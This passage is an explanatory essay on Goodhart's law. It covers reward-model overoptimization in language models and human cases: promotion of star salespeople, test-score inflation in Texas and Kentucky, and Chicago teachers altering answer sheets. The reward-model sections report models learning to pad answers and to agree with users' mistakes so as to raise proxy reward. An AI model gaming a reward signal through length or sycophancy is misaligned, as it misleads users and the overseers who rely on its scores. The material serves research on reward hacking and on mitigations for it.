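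All of this is an interpretation of fitted curves. Gao and colleagues did not measure the proxy's random error separately, or test whether the proxy became less accurate on the answers that optimization favored. The $\beta$ term is the remainder after fitting a straight line, and that line is itself uncertain because they could not find a formula that fitted the proxy reward well. Error that depends on quality within the familiar range could also produce a decline.

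A reward model learns from one distribution of answers, and optimization then changes that distribution, so there is good reason to suspect that the model will be less reliable on the new answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore does not guarantee good results, because the held-out answers come from the old distribution. The model needs to be accurate on the answers that optimization will produce.

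Best-of-$n$ selects answers that are very rare in the proxies' training distribution but still within it, because the proxies were trained on the language model's own answers and best-of-$n$ can only return answers that the same model might have written. A proxy trained on 90,000 comparisons has at most 180,000 answers in its training data, spread over many instructions, so the data probably includes few answers like the top one in 60,000 for a particular instruction. Reinforcement learning can go further and produce text that the original model would practically never write.

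True quality doesn't always fall when a model reaches an extreme. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training pushed a legal reasoning model's answers to the length limit. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero throughout.

One way to test the attribution would be to retrain the reward model on fresh answers as optimization proceeds. If the decline comes from unfamiliar answers, this should postpone it. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies in that case. Divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, train a new reward model before each, and assume that every round starts the curve afresh with the same coefficients. Each round then gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, so together they gain

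$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The extra term, $\beta d \log k$, offsets the loss from $\beta$ and does not change the $\alpha$ term, as expected if $\beta$ reflects unfamiliarity and $\alpha$ reflects noise. However, the fresh start is an assumption here, and the experiment was left to others.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, with a theory behind it and larger models. They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

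$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

Their theory treats answers as random draws. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons, the data cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. Even a developer who knew the exact quality of each of these could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of $m$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. The KL budget sets a similar limit, because $K$ nats allow a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers. Combining the two gives an upper bound on the gain:

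$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Suppose $\sigma = 1$, one answer in a thousand is relevant, and there are 300,000 comparisons. The data then support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and increasing the KL budget beyond 6.4 nats doesn't raise that limit. Ten times as much data would raise it only to 4.2. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order.

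The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-$n$ with various $n$, and recorded the highest average gold reward. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better for this proxy. The returns to more comparisons clearly diminish steeply, but the evidence for the square root is weaker.

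Label noise made surprisingly little difference to the pattern. In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, with the better answer more likely to win, and about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The same formula still fitted, though less closely.

### Is the decline caused by error or by loss of range?

Aouad and colleagues describe reward optimization as similar to choosing among normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons. This resembles regressional Goodhart, but error alone does not produce a decline in their theory. Gold reward reaches a ceiling and does not fall with further optimization. Their proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward in light of the comparisons, so an answer that appears in none of them gets the average. The expected proxy reward of the chosen answer then equals its expected gold reward, and a developer who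 maximizes one also maximizes the other.

Real reward models score any text, and nothing in their training pulls the score back toward the average when the text is unfamiliar. Suppose 99% of answers are familiar, and their proxy score equals quality, with variance 1, plus an error with variance 0.25. The other 1% are just as good on average, but their scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between proxy and quality is 0.86 across all answers and 0.89 without the unfamiliar ones, so they would barely affect an ordinary accuracy check. The table shows what happens when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold.

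| Threshold | Share of answers kept | Average quality of the familiar ones | Average quality of all kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 | 1.5% | 2.31 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.67 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 3.42 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 4.18 | 0.03 |

As the score threshold rises, the true quality of the selected answers rises, peaks and then collapses, because at high thresholds nearly all of them are unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrated by chance. Quality falls only because the model's errors are larger where it has little training data.

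The newer theory favors loss of range as the explanation, but only by elimination. In that theory, true quality levels off when the proxy is a sensible estimate from noisy comparisons, and declines only if the proxy is overconfident about answers it has no basis for scoring. The experiments add little on this point, because Aouad and colleagues measured the height of the peak and did not investigate why quality fell after it. They also didn't train a language model by reinforcement learning, and their gold scores were not quite normally distributed.

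How far quality eventually falls would help show what kind of error the proxy has. In the example above, quality falls only to the average of unselected answers. Gao and colleagues' formulas have no such floor, and the researchers expect the loss of quality to be unbounded in the limit. An unbounded loss requires a proxy that is systematically wrong, like the straight line that kept rewarding more detail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models systematic error by splitting the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. If the two parts are correlated differently in use than in the preference data, training can lower the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

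### Promoting the best salespeople

Organizations can also push a proxy beyond its proper use without anyone cheating. A firm that needs a sales manager often promotes its best salesperson, although managing takes different skills. The Peter Principle, from a satirical 1969 book, is the idea that employees in a hierarchy tend to rise to their level of incompetence.

Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested this with records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. They judged each manager by how much workers' sales changed when those workers moved to or from that manager. A worker with twice the sales of a colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among those promoted, having twice the sales before promotion was associated with 6.1% lower sales by each subordinate.

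That comparison could mislead, because a poor salesperson who gets promoted must have had other strengths. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at marginal cases, people who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many workers that month. On a logarithmic scale where the average manager scores 0, marginal managers from the bottom third of sales scored 0.62, those from the middle third −0.02 and those from the top third −0.50. The firms were accepting weaker managers to promote strong sellers.

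This could just be regression to the mean. Lazear (2003) argued in *The Peter Principle* that promoted workers would disappoint even if firms promoted the right people, because those who meet the promotion standard have, on average, been lucky. If ability and luck vary equally, a worker's expected ability is half their score, so a firm that wants managers with an ability of 2 should require a score of about 4. This is the regressional model again, with a slope of 0.5.

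Lazear's account doesn't fit the sales data, however. In it, the top seller's performance drops after promotion, but the top seller is still the best candidate. Luck can weaken the relation between sales and later performance as a manager, but can't make it negative, and Benson and colleagues found a negative relation. The relation was also negative for managers who took over a team other than their old one, so a lucky spell for the whole team doesn't explain it.

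Causal Goodhart doesn't fit the firm's choice well either, because choosing whom to promote doesn't raise anyone's sales. Workers who sell harder to win a promotion may well raise the proxy without becoming better managers, but the study does not measure that.

Sales seems to have been a poor proxy for managerial quality all along, rather than a good one pushed too far, as in extremal Goodhart. Promotion does take people out of the job in which the firm measured them, but that happens to every new manager, not only to the star sellers. If sales were a good guide in the ordinary range and failed at the top, managerial quality should hold up from the bottom third by sales to the middle third and then drop. Instead, it fell by 0.64 over the first step and by 0.48 over the second. These estimates are imprecise, but they give no sign of a range in which more sales meant a better manager.

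Firms may also knowingly accept weaker managers, because promotion rewards sales as well as filling a post. Benson and colleagues estimate that subordinates' sales would be about 30% higher if firms promoted the person on each team predicted to be the best manager, though the estimate doesn't account for any loss of motivation among sellers. Firms with larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, put less weight on sales when they promote.

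Experience of working with colleagues on sales seemed to predict good managers better than sales revenue did, though the evidence for it was weaker. If firms gave it more weight, workers could fake collaboration by sharing credit for their sales. Revenue is harder to fake, which may be one reason firms stick with it.

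## Causal Goodhart: raising the measure without producing the goal

A firm that promotes its top salesperson uses the measure, sales, only to decide whom to promote. People often try to raise the measure itself, though. If the measure and the goal were correlated but neither caused the other, this effort may do nothing for the goal.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases, each of which can be drawn as a chain of arrows from causes to effects. In the first, the proxy and the goal have a shared cause $X$:

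$$\text{proxy} \leftarrow X \rightarrow \text{goal}$$

Their example is two school tests whose scores are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains every pupil in test-taking, both scores rise, but pupils no longer differ in that skill, so the correlation falls. Suppose $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy and the goal each equal $X$ plus independent error with variance 0.25. Their correlation is 0.8. If the regulator sets $X$ to 2 for everybody, the average proxy and the average goal both rise to 2, but the correlation drops to zero. The intervention has improved the goal, but the proxy is now useless for finding further improvements, and a regulator who keeps trying to raise it will waste effort.

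In the second case, the goal affects the proxy through an intermediate variable:

$$\text{goal} \rightarrow X \rightarrow \text{proxy}$$

For example, a child who understands a topic can recite the method, and reciting the method earns marks. If a teacher drills the recitation, marks rise without any change in understanding. With the same numbers, the average proxy is now 2 and the average goal is 0.

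In the third case, someone sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes a grade. The new value doesn't depend on the goal, no matter how the two were connected before.

Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal type for interventions by the regulator. They classify the same intervention as adversarial when an agent makes it in response to an incentive, though they note that the agent may use any of these three routes. Coaching for a test can therefore belong to both types. The causal diagram shows why raising the measure didn't produce the goal, and the agent's aims determine whether the failure was also adversarial.

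### How a correct correlation misleads

Suppose that people who have more to tell the reader write longer answers. Let an answer's quality be its information content $I$, with variance 1, and let its length be $L = I + W$, where $W$ is wordiness, independent of $I$, with variance 0.25. Among answers that people have already written, the regressional formula gives an expected information content of $0.8L$. A developer who picks an answer 2 units longer than average can therefore expect 1.6 units more information.

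Now suppose the developer takes an average answer and pads it until it is 2 units longer. The gain in information is zero. Statisticians who study causes write the difference like this:

$$\mathbb{E}[I \mid L = 2] = 1.6 \qquad \mathbb{E}[I \mid \text{do}(L = 2)] = 0$$

The first expression describes answers that happen to have length 2, and the second describes answers that someone has made that long. The 0.8 is correct, and more answers would only confirm it. Causal Goodhart therefore differs from errors caused by small samples or crude models. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that it can occur even when the original relationship is known with certainty and understood correctly. A company with an accurate model of the wind in a valley can still get less power from its windmills than it expected, because enough windmills will slow the wind.

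Someone who knows the causal structure can avoid some of these mistakes, but a model that learns from data usually doesn't know it. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that learning without this knowledge leads to a mismatch between the proxy and the true goal. They distinguish three structures in which this happens, the first being the familiar shared cause.

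### Gains that stay on one test

High-stakes school testing is the best-documented organizational case. Everet Lindquist, an early developer of standardized tests, described the problem in 1951, before Goodhart's law was formulated. He warned that continued use of a test would "reduce the correlation between the test series and the criterion series", where the criterion is the achievement that the test was supposed to indicate.

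In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate, and the scores affected the evaluations of teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared them with Texan results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for schools. If children were reading better, both sets of scores should have gone up.

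Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS, the Texas state test, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. Texas reading scores on NAEP, the national test, rose by less than half as much, 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color. Some of that NAEP rise wasn't specific to Texas, since white pupils across the country gained about 0.05 and pupils of color gained at least as much as they did in Texas. In fourth-grade math, Texas NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 over a four-year period, clearly faster than in the country as a whole, but TAAS scores rose faster still.

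The two tests also gave different results on racial inequality. By 1998 the reading gap between black and white fourth graders was one standard deviation on NAEP and had grown slightly since 1994. On the TAAS it was about half as large and shrinking.

Klein and colleagues also collected a smaller set of data by giving three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the TAAS. Schools that did well on one of the three also did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But schools' averages on TAAS math and on the other math test had a correlation of only 0.02, compared with 0.46 for individual pupils' scores. TAAS math correlated strongly with TAAS reading (0.85). One would expect this pattern if schools differed mainly in how well they prepared pupils for the TAAS itself. With only 20 schools from one part of the state, though, the true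 correlation between the two math tests could easily be 0.4, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize.

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, told Education Week (2008) that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's test from 1992 to 1994 while slipping a little on NAEP. He called the state gains "bogus".

A study by the economist Brian Jacob found that scores in Chicago rose sharply after the city attached consequences to its test in 1996, but that younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam. In *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), Jacob and Levitt describe a later retest of about 120 classrooms that they helped the city carry out. Classes with large gains and no sign of cheating kept almost all of those gains. This is consistent with the earlier finding because the retest was another version of the same exam, and pupils who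 had practiced its usual kinds of question would have done well on both versions. The retest could therefore expose altered answer sheets but not coaching, which takes a different test to detect.

Scores on different tests can diverge for innocent reasons, which limits all of these comparisons. A state test may follow the state's curriculum more closely than NAEP does, and pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count. Low effort wouldn't explain the Texas result unless pupils tried less each year. Klein and colleagues thought narrow preparation was a plausible cause but did not test that explanation.

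*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a polemical article, instead blames American score inflation on deliberate cheating by educators. It argues that the evidence for coaching is thin, and objects that the first item in it is a study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The Texan and Kentucky comparisons partly answer this objection, since the tests there are public and well known. But they don't rule out cheating, which Klein and colleagues list among the possible distortions. The Chicago classes that made large gains honestly are better evidence that scores can rise a lot without cheating.

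### Coaching without bad intent

Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, distinguishes two ways honest teaching can inflate scores. Reallocation is moving time toward the material the test covers, and coaching is teaching incidental features of the test, such as the format of its questions.

Reallocating teaching time can make test scores misleading even if every answer reflects real knowledge. Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics, and the test covers five of them. A teacher spends 10 hours on each topic, and each hour adds 5 points of mastery, so pupils know 50% of each topic. If the teacher moves 4 hours from each untested topic to a different tested one, the test score rises from 50 to 70. Pupils now know 70% of the tested topics and 30% of the others, so their average across the subject is still 50%. Koretz points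 out that reallocation is good if the tested topics matter more. It inflates scores only when the neglected topics matter too.

Coaching distorts the measurement of a single topic. Test writers like right-angled triangles with sides in simple whole-number ratios, such as 3:4:5, because the arithmetic is easy. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested memorizing the common ratios. As in the second of the three diagrams, a pupil who does this can give the length of such a triangle's third side without understanding Pythagoras's theorem, which used to be the way to get the answer.

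Neither practice requires a teacher to do anything they believe is wrong. Koretz notes that the first study to find score inflation, in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure but faced none of the tangible sanctions that later became common. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that Kentucky's teachers, when surveyed, credited their schools' first gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. So many of them understood afterwards that the scores overstated the learning, but that doesn't mean they set out to overstate it. A teacher may sincerely think that the state tests what children most need, and teach accordingly. Either practice becomes intentional gaming only if the teacher knows that it doesn't help the children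 learn.

### Length and agreement in reward models

Reward models pick up incidental features in a similar way. If labelers prefer informative answers, and informative answers are usually longer, then length predicts the labelers' choices, and a reward model trained to predict those choices is likely to score long answers highly. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments in the same setting, optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

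In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public sets of preferences about helpfulness and found that answer length was strongly correlated with reward. Much of the rise in reward during reinforcement learning came from the answers getting longer. When they repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward based on length alone, it reproduced most of the apparent improvement over the starting model.

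The improvement may have been fake, because the researchers used language models instead of human judges to compare answers, and such judges may like length for its own sake. But the longer answers may also have been better, since a model that at first answers too briefly can improve by writing more. Either way, the experiment shows that a reward model can add very little beyond a word count without anyone noticing from the headline results.

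Agreement with the user is another such feature. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that labelers were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's own views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. Most users are right about many things, so answers that agree with them are often correct, but training can increase agreement without increasing accuracy.

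| | Coaching for a test | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| What went together at first | Knowing the subject and doing well on the test's usual questions | Having more to tell the reader and writing more |
| What someone pushed | Practice on those questions | The probability of long answers |
| Why the goal didn't follow | Familiarity with the questions doesn't help on other tests | Padding adds words but no information |

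The two cases match closely, except that a teacher knows what is on the test. Reinforcement learning works without such knowledge, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for their scores. Length corresponds only to coaching, because in both cases something irrelevant is rewarded. Reallocation would correspond to optimizing against a reward model that leaves out something relevant, such as factual accuracy that labelers had no time to check.

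### Reward models that ignore the wrong features

Length and quality are correlated in the training data, so one remedy is to add data in which they aren't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), by Srivastava and colleagues, does this with two kinds of artificial comparison. In the first, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on something that matters, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to tell the versions apart. In the second, the two answers differ mainly in ways that shouldn't matter, and the label is a tie. Training on ties pushes the two scores together, so the reward model learns to disregard such differences. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, improved by up to 5.4%, and by up to 13.2% in one category. The method also kept its advantage in best-of-$n$ sampling as $n$ grew, which matters more here because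 ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward model behaves under optimization pressure.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), by Chaoqi Wang and colleagues, instead changes the training objective. It penalizes the reward model if its internal representation of answers differs systematically between, for example, short and long ones. The aim is to keep the score the same when only an irrelevant feature changes. In their experiments, this reduced several biases, including those toward length and agreement. But if the penalty is too strong and informative answers really are longer, the reward model will lose some of its ability to recognize information, because it must treat short and long answers alike. The artificial ties avoid this problem as long as the rewritten answers differ only in irrelevant features.

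Koretz's advice to test designers follows the same logic. Every test needs some format, but if the format and other incidental features change from year to year, teachers gain less by drilling students on them.

### Telling causal error from random error

Gao and colleagues treat regressional Goodhart as a special case of causal Goodhart, because random error is correlated with the proxy score that contains it, but selecting for that error doesn't improve quality. Causal effects would therefore look like regressional ones in their data, and a graph of the proxy and gold rewards can't show whether optimization selected for random error or for length.

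Best-of-$n$ sampling provides a further reason for the resemblance, because it selects among finished answers without altering them. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, a regulator who ignores a shared cause but only selects gets a worse regressional effect or an extremal one, not a causal one. In the wordiness example, selecting long answers still brings 0.8 units of information per unit of length. Padding brings none, and only a method that changes how the model writes, such as reinforcement learning, can teach it to pad. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward, which would fit padding. But it then reached a higher peak than best-of-$n$, which padding doesn't explain.

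A direct experiment would take a large set of answers of ordinary length, make a longer copy of each that adds no information, and score both versions. Random error should average out, leaving the mean proxy score about the same. If the proxy score rises and the quality doesn't, the proxy is rewarding length itself, and the error is causal. Length can also be an extremal problem, and Gao and colleagues use it as an example of that too. In that case, longer answers would be better in the ordinary range but stop being better beyond it. Testing for this would require answers ranging from short to very long, with the extra words elaborating on the content as they do in practice.

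Another test would be to train many reward models on separate samples of comparisons and average their scores. Errors due to chance would mostly cancel out because they differ between samples, but a preference for length would remain because the same correlation is in every sample.

Neither test can rely on the gold model alone. If that model also favors long answers, padding will raise both scores and the error will go undetected. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. People would need to judge the edited answers, preferably with time to check the content, or the tests would need questions whose answers a computer can verify.

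## Adversarial Goodhart: deliberate manipulation by teachers and managers

A teacher who changes a child's wrong answer to the right one is deliberately manipulating the score, without believing that this helps the child. By contrast, a teacher can drill the format of a test because they honestly believe it helps, and reinforcement learning can make a model pad its answers even though nobody asked for padding.

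### What makes an act intentional gaming

An agent intentionally games a measure if they can tell the measure from the goal, act in order to raise the measure, and know that the act doesn't serve the goal. A new teacher who thinks test scores and learning are the same thing doesn't meet the first condition. A teacher who spends an extra week on fractions because the class finds them hard doesn't meet the second, since any rise in scores wasn't the purpose. A teacher who drills students to raise their scores, but sincerely believes that drilling helps them learn, doesn't meet the third.

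People who game a measure often hide it, but gaming doesn't require concealment. The contractors in Texarkana who taught children the answers to test items defended themselves publicly. People also hide honest mistakes, since whether they hide an act depends mostly on the penalty for it.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) describe a borderline case from their search for cheating in Chicago. Nearly every pupil in some classrooms ended the test with a long run of B's, or with B and C alternating. Either the teachers had filled in the blanks or they had told the pupils how to do it. The test had no penalty for guessing, so ten blanks filled at random on four-option questions are worth 2.5 marks on average. A teacher could openly defend this as good test-taking strategy, and Jacob and Levitt did not count it as cheating. It is still gaming by the three conditions, because the teacher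 knows that filling in blanks this way teaches the pupils nothing.

The motive needn't be selfish either. Starting in 1997, Chicago made third and sixth graders with very low scores repeat the year unless they passed a summer retest. A teacher might have falsified a child's score out of kindness, altering answers so that the child wouldn't have to repeat the year.

### Misalignment, Campbell's law and cobras

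Intentional gaming and adversarial Goodhart overlap but aren't the same. Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by the source of the agent's interest in the measure.

In adversarial misalignment the agent already has aims of their own, knows that the regulator is going to select on some measure, and acts first. Manheim and Garrabrant name one version of this after Campbell, though it is much narrower than what Campbell wrote about. The agent sees which measure the regulator has chosen and then picks a measure that works together with it:

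$$M_R = G_R + X \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

Here $M_R$, the regulator's measure, is the regulator's goal plus an error $X$. The agent's measure $M_A$ is the agent's own goal $G_A$ multiplied by $X$. If $X$ averages zero and is unrelated to $G_A$, $M_A$ is uncorrelated with $G_A$ across all the options, and it becomes useful to the agent only once the regulator starts selecting.

Suppose a city grades bids for contracts. A bid's grade is its quality, which follows a standard normal distribution, plus 0.5 if the presentation is polished or minus 0.5 if it isn't. Polish is unrelated to quality. A consultant who prepares the shortlist wants some friends to win. Without changing any bids or paying anyone, the consultant fills half the list with polished bids from friends and half with unpolished bids from strangers. The city accepts every bid with a grade above 2. A friend's bid therefore needs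 a quality above 1.5, which 6.7% of bids reach, and a stranger's needs a quality above 2.5, which 0.6% reach. As a result, the friends win about 91% of the contracts.

In the remaining subtypes, the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. The reward gives the agent a reason to raise the regulator's measure, in addition to its existing goals. In the normal cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the measure that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was fixed, such as the number of cobras in captivity. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects which cases are measured. A school that earns a bonus for average gains, and can choose who sits the test, might enter pupils who had an unlucky day last year, because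 their scores will probably rise without any help.

By definition, the agent in adversarial misalignment knows what the regulator will do. A cobra effect does not require this knowledge, so a teacher who teaches to the test can cause one without intending to game anything.

### Searching for altered answer sheets

Teachers who change answers don't report it, so Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from pupils' answers. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 of the Chicago public schools gave on the reading and math sections of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills between 1993 and 2000, more than 40,000 classroom-years in all. Staff had considerable opportunity to cheat because the tests reached schools a week or two early, and after the test staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray pencil marks and darkening faint ones.

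The first thing they looked for was a jump in scores that didn't last. They ranked all classrooms by their gain this year and by the same pupils' gain the year after, with ranks running from 0 to 1, and computed

$$\text{SCORE} = (\text{rank}_{t})^2 + (1 - \text{rank}_{t+1})^2$$

A class at the 95th percentile this year whose pupils are at the 5th percentile next year scores about 1.8. A class that gains a lot in both years scores about 0.9, and one that is average in both scores 0.5.

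The second sign was patterns of answers that rarely arise by chance. They estimated how likely each pupil was to give each possible answer to each question, based on the pupil's background and past and future scores. They then measured four things about a class: the most improbable block of identical answers, the overall similarity of answers, how unevenly that similarity was spread over the questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones. In one classroom they show in full, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test, where the questions are difficult. That class gained 1.7 grade equivalents (years of normal progress), compared with an average of 0.9, and its scores fell the following year.

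For most classrooms the two signs had almost nothing to do with each other. Classes with fairly odd answers were hardly more likely to have a jump and a fall than classes with ordinary answers. Only among the very oddest did the frequency of jumps shoot up. Jacob and Levitt took this excess as their estimate of cheating:

$$\hat{N}_{\text{cheat}} = N_{\text{both}} - N \cdot s \cdot a$$

$N$ is the number of classrooms and $N_{\text{both}}$ is the number that are extreme on both signs. The share of honest classes that would have a jump and fall is $s$, and the share that would have odd answers is $a$, both estimated from classes that were only slightly above average on the other sign. On a given test, about 1.1% of classrooms were in the top 5% on both signs. If the two signs were unrelated, the expected share would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

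After accounting for classrooms that cheated on more than one of the four tests, they concluded that at least 4 to 5% of classrooms cheated each year, about 200 in all. Stricter and looser cutoffs gave between 3.4% and 5.6%. The estimate is a lower bound because the method misses many cases. To measure how many, they altered real answer sheets. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught fewer than 4% of the cases. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught over half of the cases if the changes were in a consecutive block and over a third if they were scattered. The method also wrongly flagged some simulated classrooms with excellent teachers, including nearly 40% of those with the largest gains, but only about one real classroom in a thousand makes gains that large.

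Because the evidence is indirect, Jacob and Levitt checked whether their method would find cheating anywhere. They randomly assigned pupils to imaginary classrooms, ran the same procedure and found no cheating. They also checked whether pupils, rather than teachers, were responsible. Pupils who copy one year would presumably copy the next, but whether a pupil was part of an improbable block of answers in one year was almost unrelated to whether they were part of one the next year (a correlation of about 0.01). Apparent cheating did recur within classrooms. A classroom that had apparently cheated on one other test was about ten times as likely as the rest to have cheated on a given test, and one that had apparently cheated on all three others was 50 times as likely. Honest teaching that emphasised one topic, such as fractions, didn't explain the patterns either, since the suspicious questions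 were no more concentrated by topic in these classrooms than elsewhere.

### What moved the cheating rate

In 1996 Chicago put elementary schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began to end "social promotion", the practice of moving children up a grade regardless of what they had learned. In classrooms whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the probability of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65, both large increases over the 1.1% baseline. Cheating didn't change significantly in classrooms one standard deviation above average, which had little to fear, or on average across all classrooms.

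The threats behind these numbers were mild. The city could close a school on probation and reassign its staff, but it had never done so to an elementary school, and teachers lost no pay when a child was held back.

Cheating also depended on opportunity and on whether scores counted. Teachers of mixed-grade classrooms, who would have had to falsify two different tests, were 65% less likely to cheat. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Within cheating classrooms, teachers were less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose scores didn't count toward the official results, a pattern that chance would not produce.

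The cheating had very little effect on the city's average. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if each cheating teacher raised a class's reading scores by two years, the additional cheating the policies caused would raise Chicago's average by about 0.01 grade equivalents, a tenth of a school month. Falsified answers can completely mislead someone judging one classroom, but they can't account for the steep rise in Chicago's scores after 1996.

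### The retest of 2002

Arne Duncan, then the head of Chicago's schools, read this work and invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for the city's annual retests. In spring 2002, trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of the test three or four weeks after the original and kept the answer sheets under guard. Jacob and Levitt had sorted the classrooms beforehand, so they could test their predictions for the first time. Scores are in points, and a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

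| Group | Classrooms | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Math: gain over the year | Math: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Odd answers, ordinary gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusation | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
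| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | | |

The most suspect classes lost more than a year's progress in reading within a month. Subtracting that loss leaves them a gain of 12.6 points for the year, slightly below the city's average of 14.3.

Two innocent explanations could account for part of the drop. Staff told the pupils that the retest wouldn't count, so the pupils may not have tried as hard. The most suspect classes were also on the list partly because of a large gain, and large gains are partly luck. Jacob and Levitt avoided this second problem in their earlier work by giving equal weight to the following year's fall in scores, but they couldn't do that in 2002 because the following year hadn't happened yet.

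The comparison groups can be used to estimate both effects. The random classes lost 2.3 points, a fair estimate of the effect of lower effort. Across all the retested classes, each additional point a class had gained went with a loss of about 0.2 points on the retest. The most suspect classes had gained 14.5 points more than the average class in reading, so luck would explain a loss of about 3 points. Lower effort and luck together would explain about 5 of the 16 points these classes lost. Jacob and Levitt were wary of the 0.2 figure because it fell to nearly zero when they looked only at classes they didn't suspect.

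Math gives a cleaner test of the luck explanation than reading, although the drop there was smaller. The honest-looking classes with large gains had improved almost as much as the most suspect ones, 28.8 points against 30.0, so the two groups should have had similar amounts of luck to lose. But the honest-looking classes lost 3.3 points, while the most suspect ones lost 10.7. The losses in the second row of the table are also hard to explain by luck. Those classes had made ordinary gains, so they had no lucky gains to lose, but they still lost 9 to 10 points. Jacob and Levitt guess that their teachers had taught them little and covered it up.

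The retest also showed a flaw in the detection method. Identical blocks of answers were the most visually striking evidence, but they predicted a falling score poorly. The best predictor by far was a class getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. The city opened investigations into 29 classrooms, and in at least two schools the pattern suggested cheating by administrators rather than individual teachers.

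### Salespeople who choose the quarter

Teachers who falsify answers break a rule that everyone knows. In sales, people often manipulate the measure with their managers' permission.

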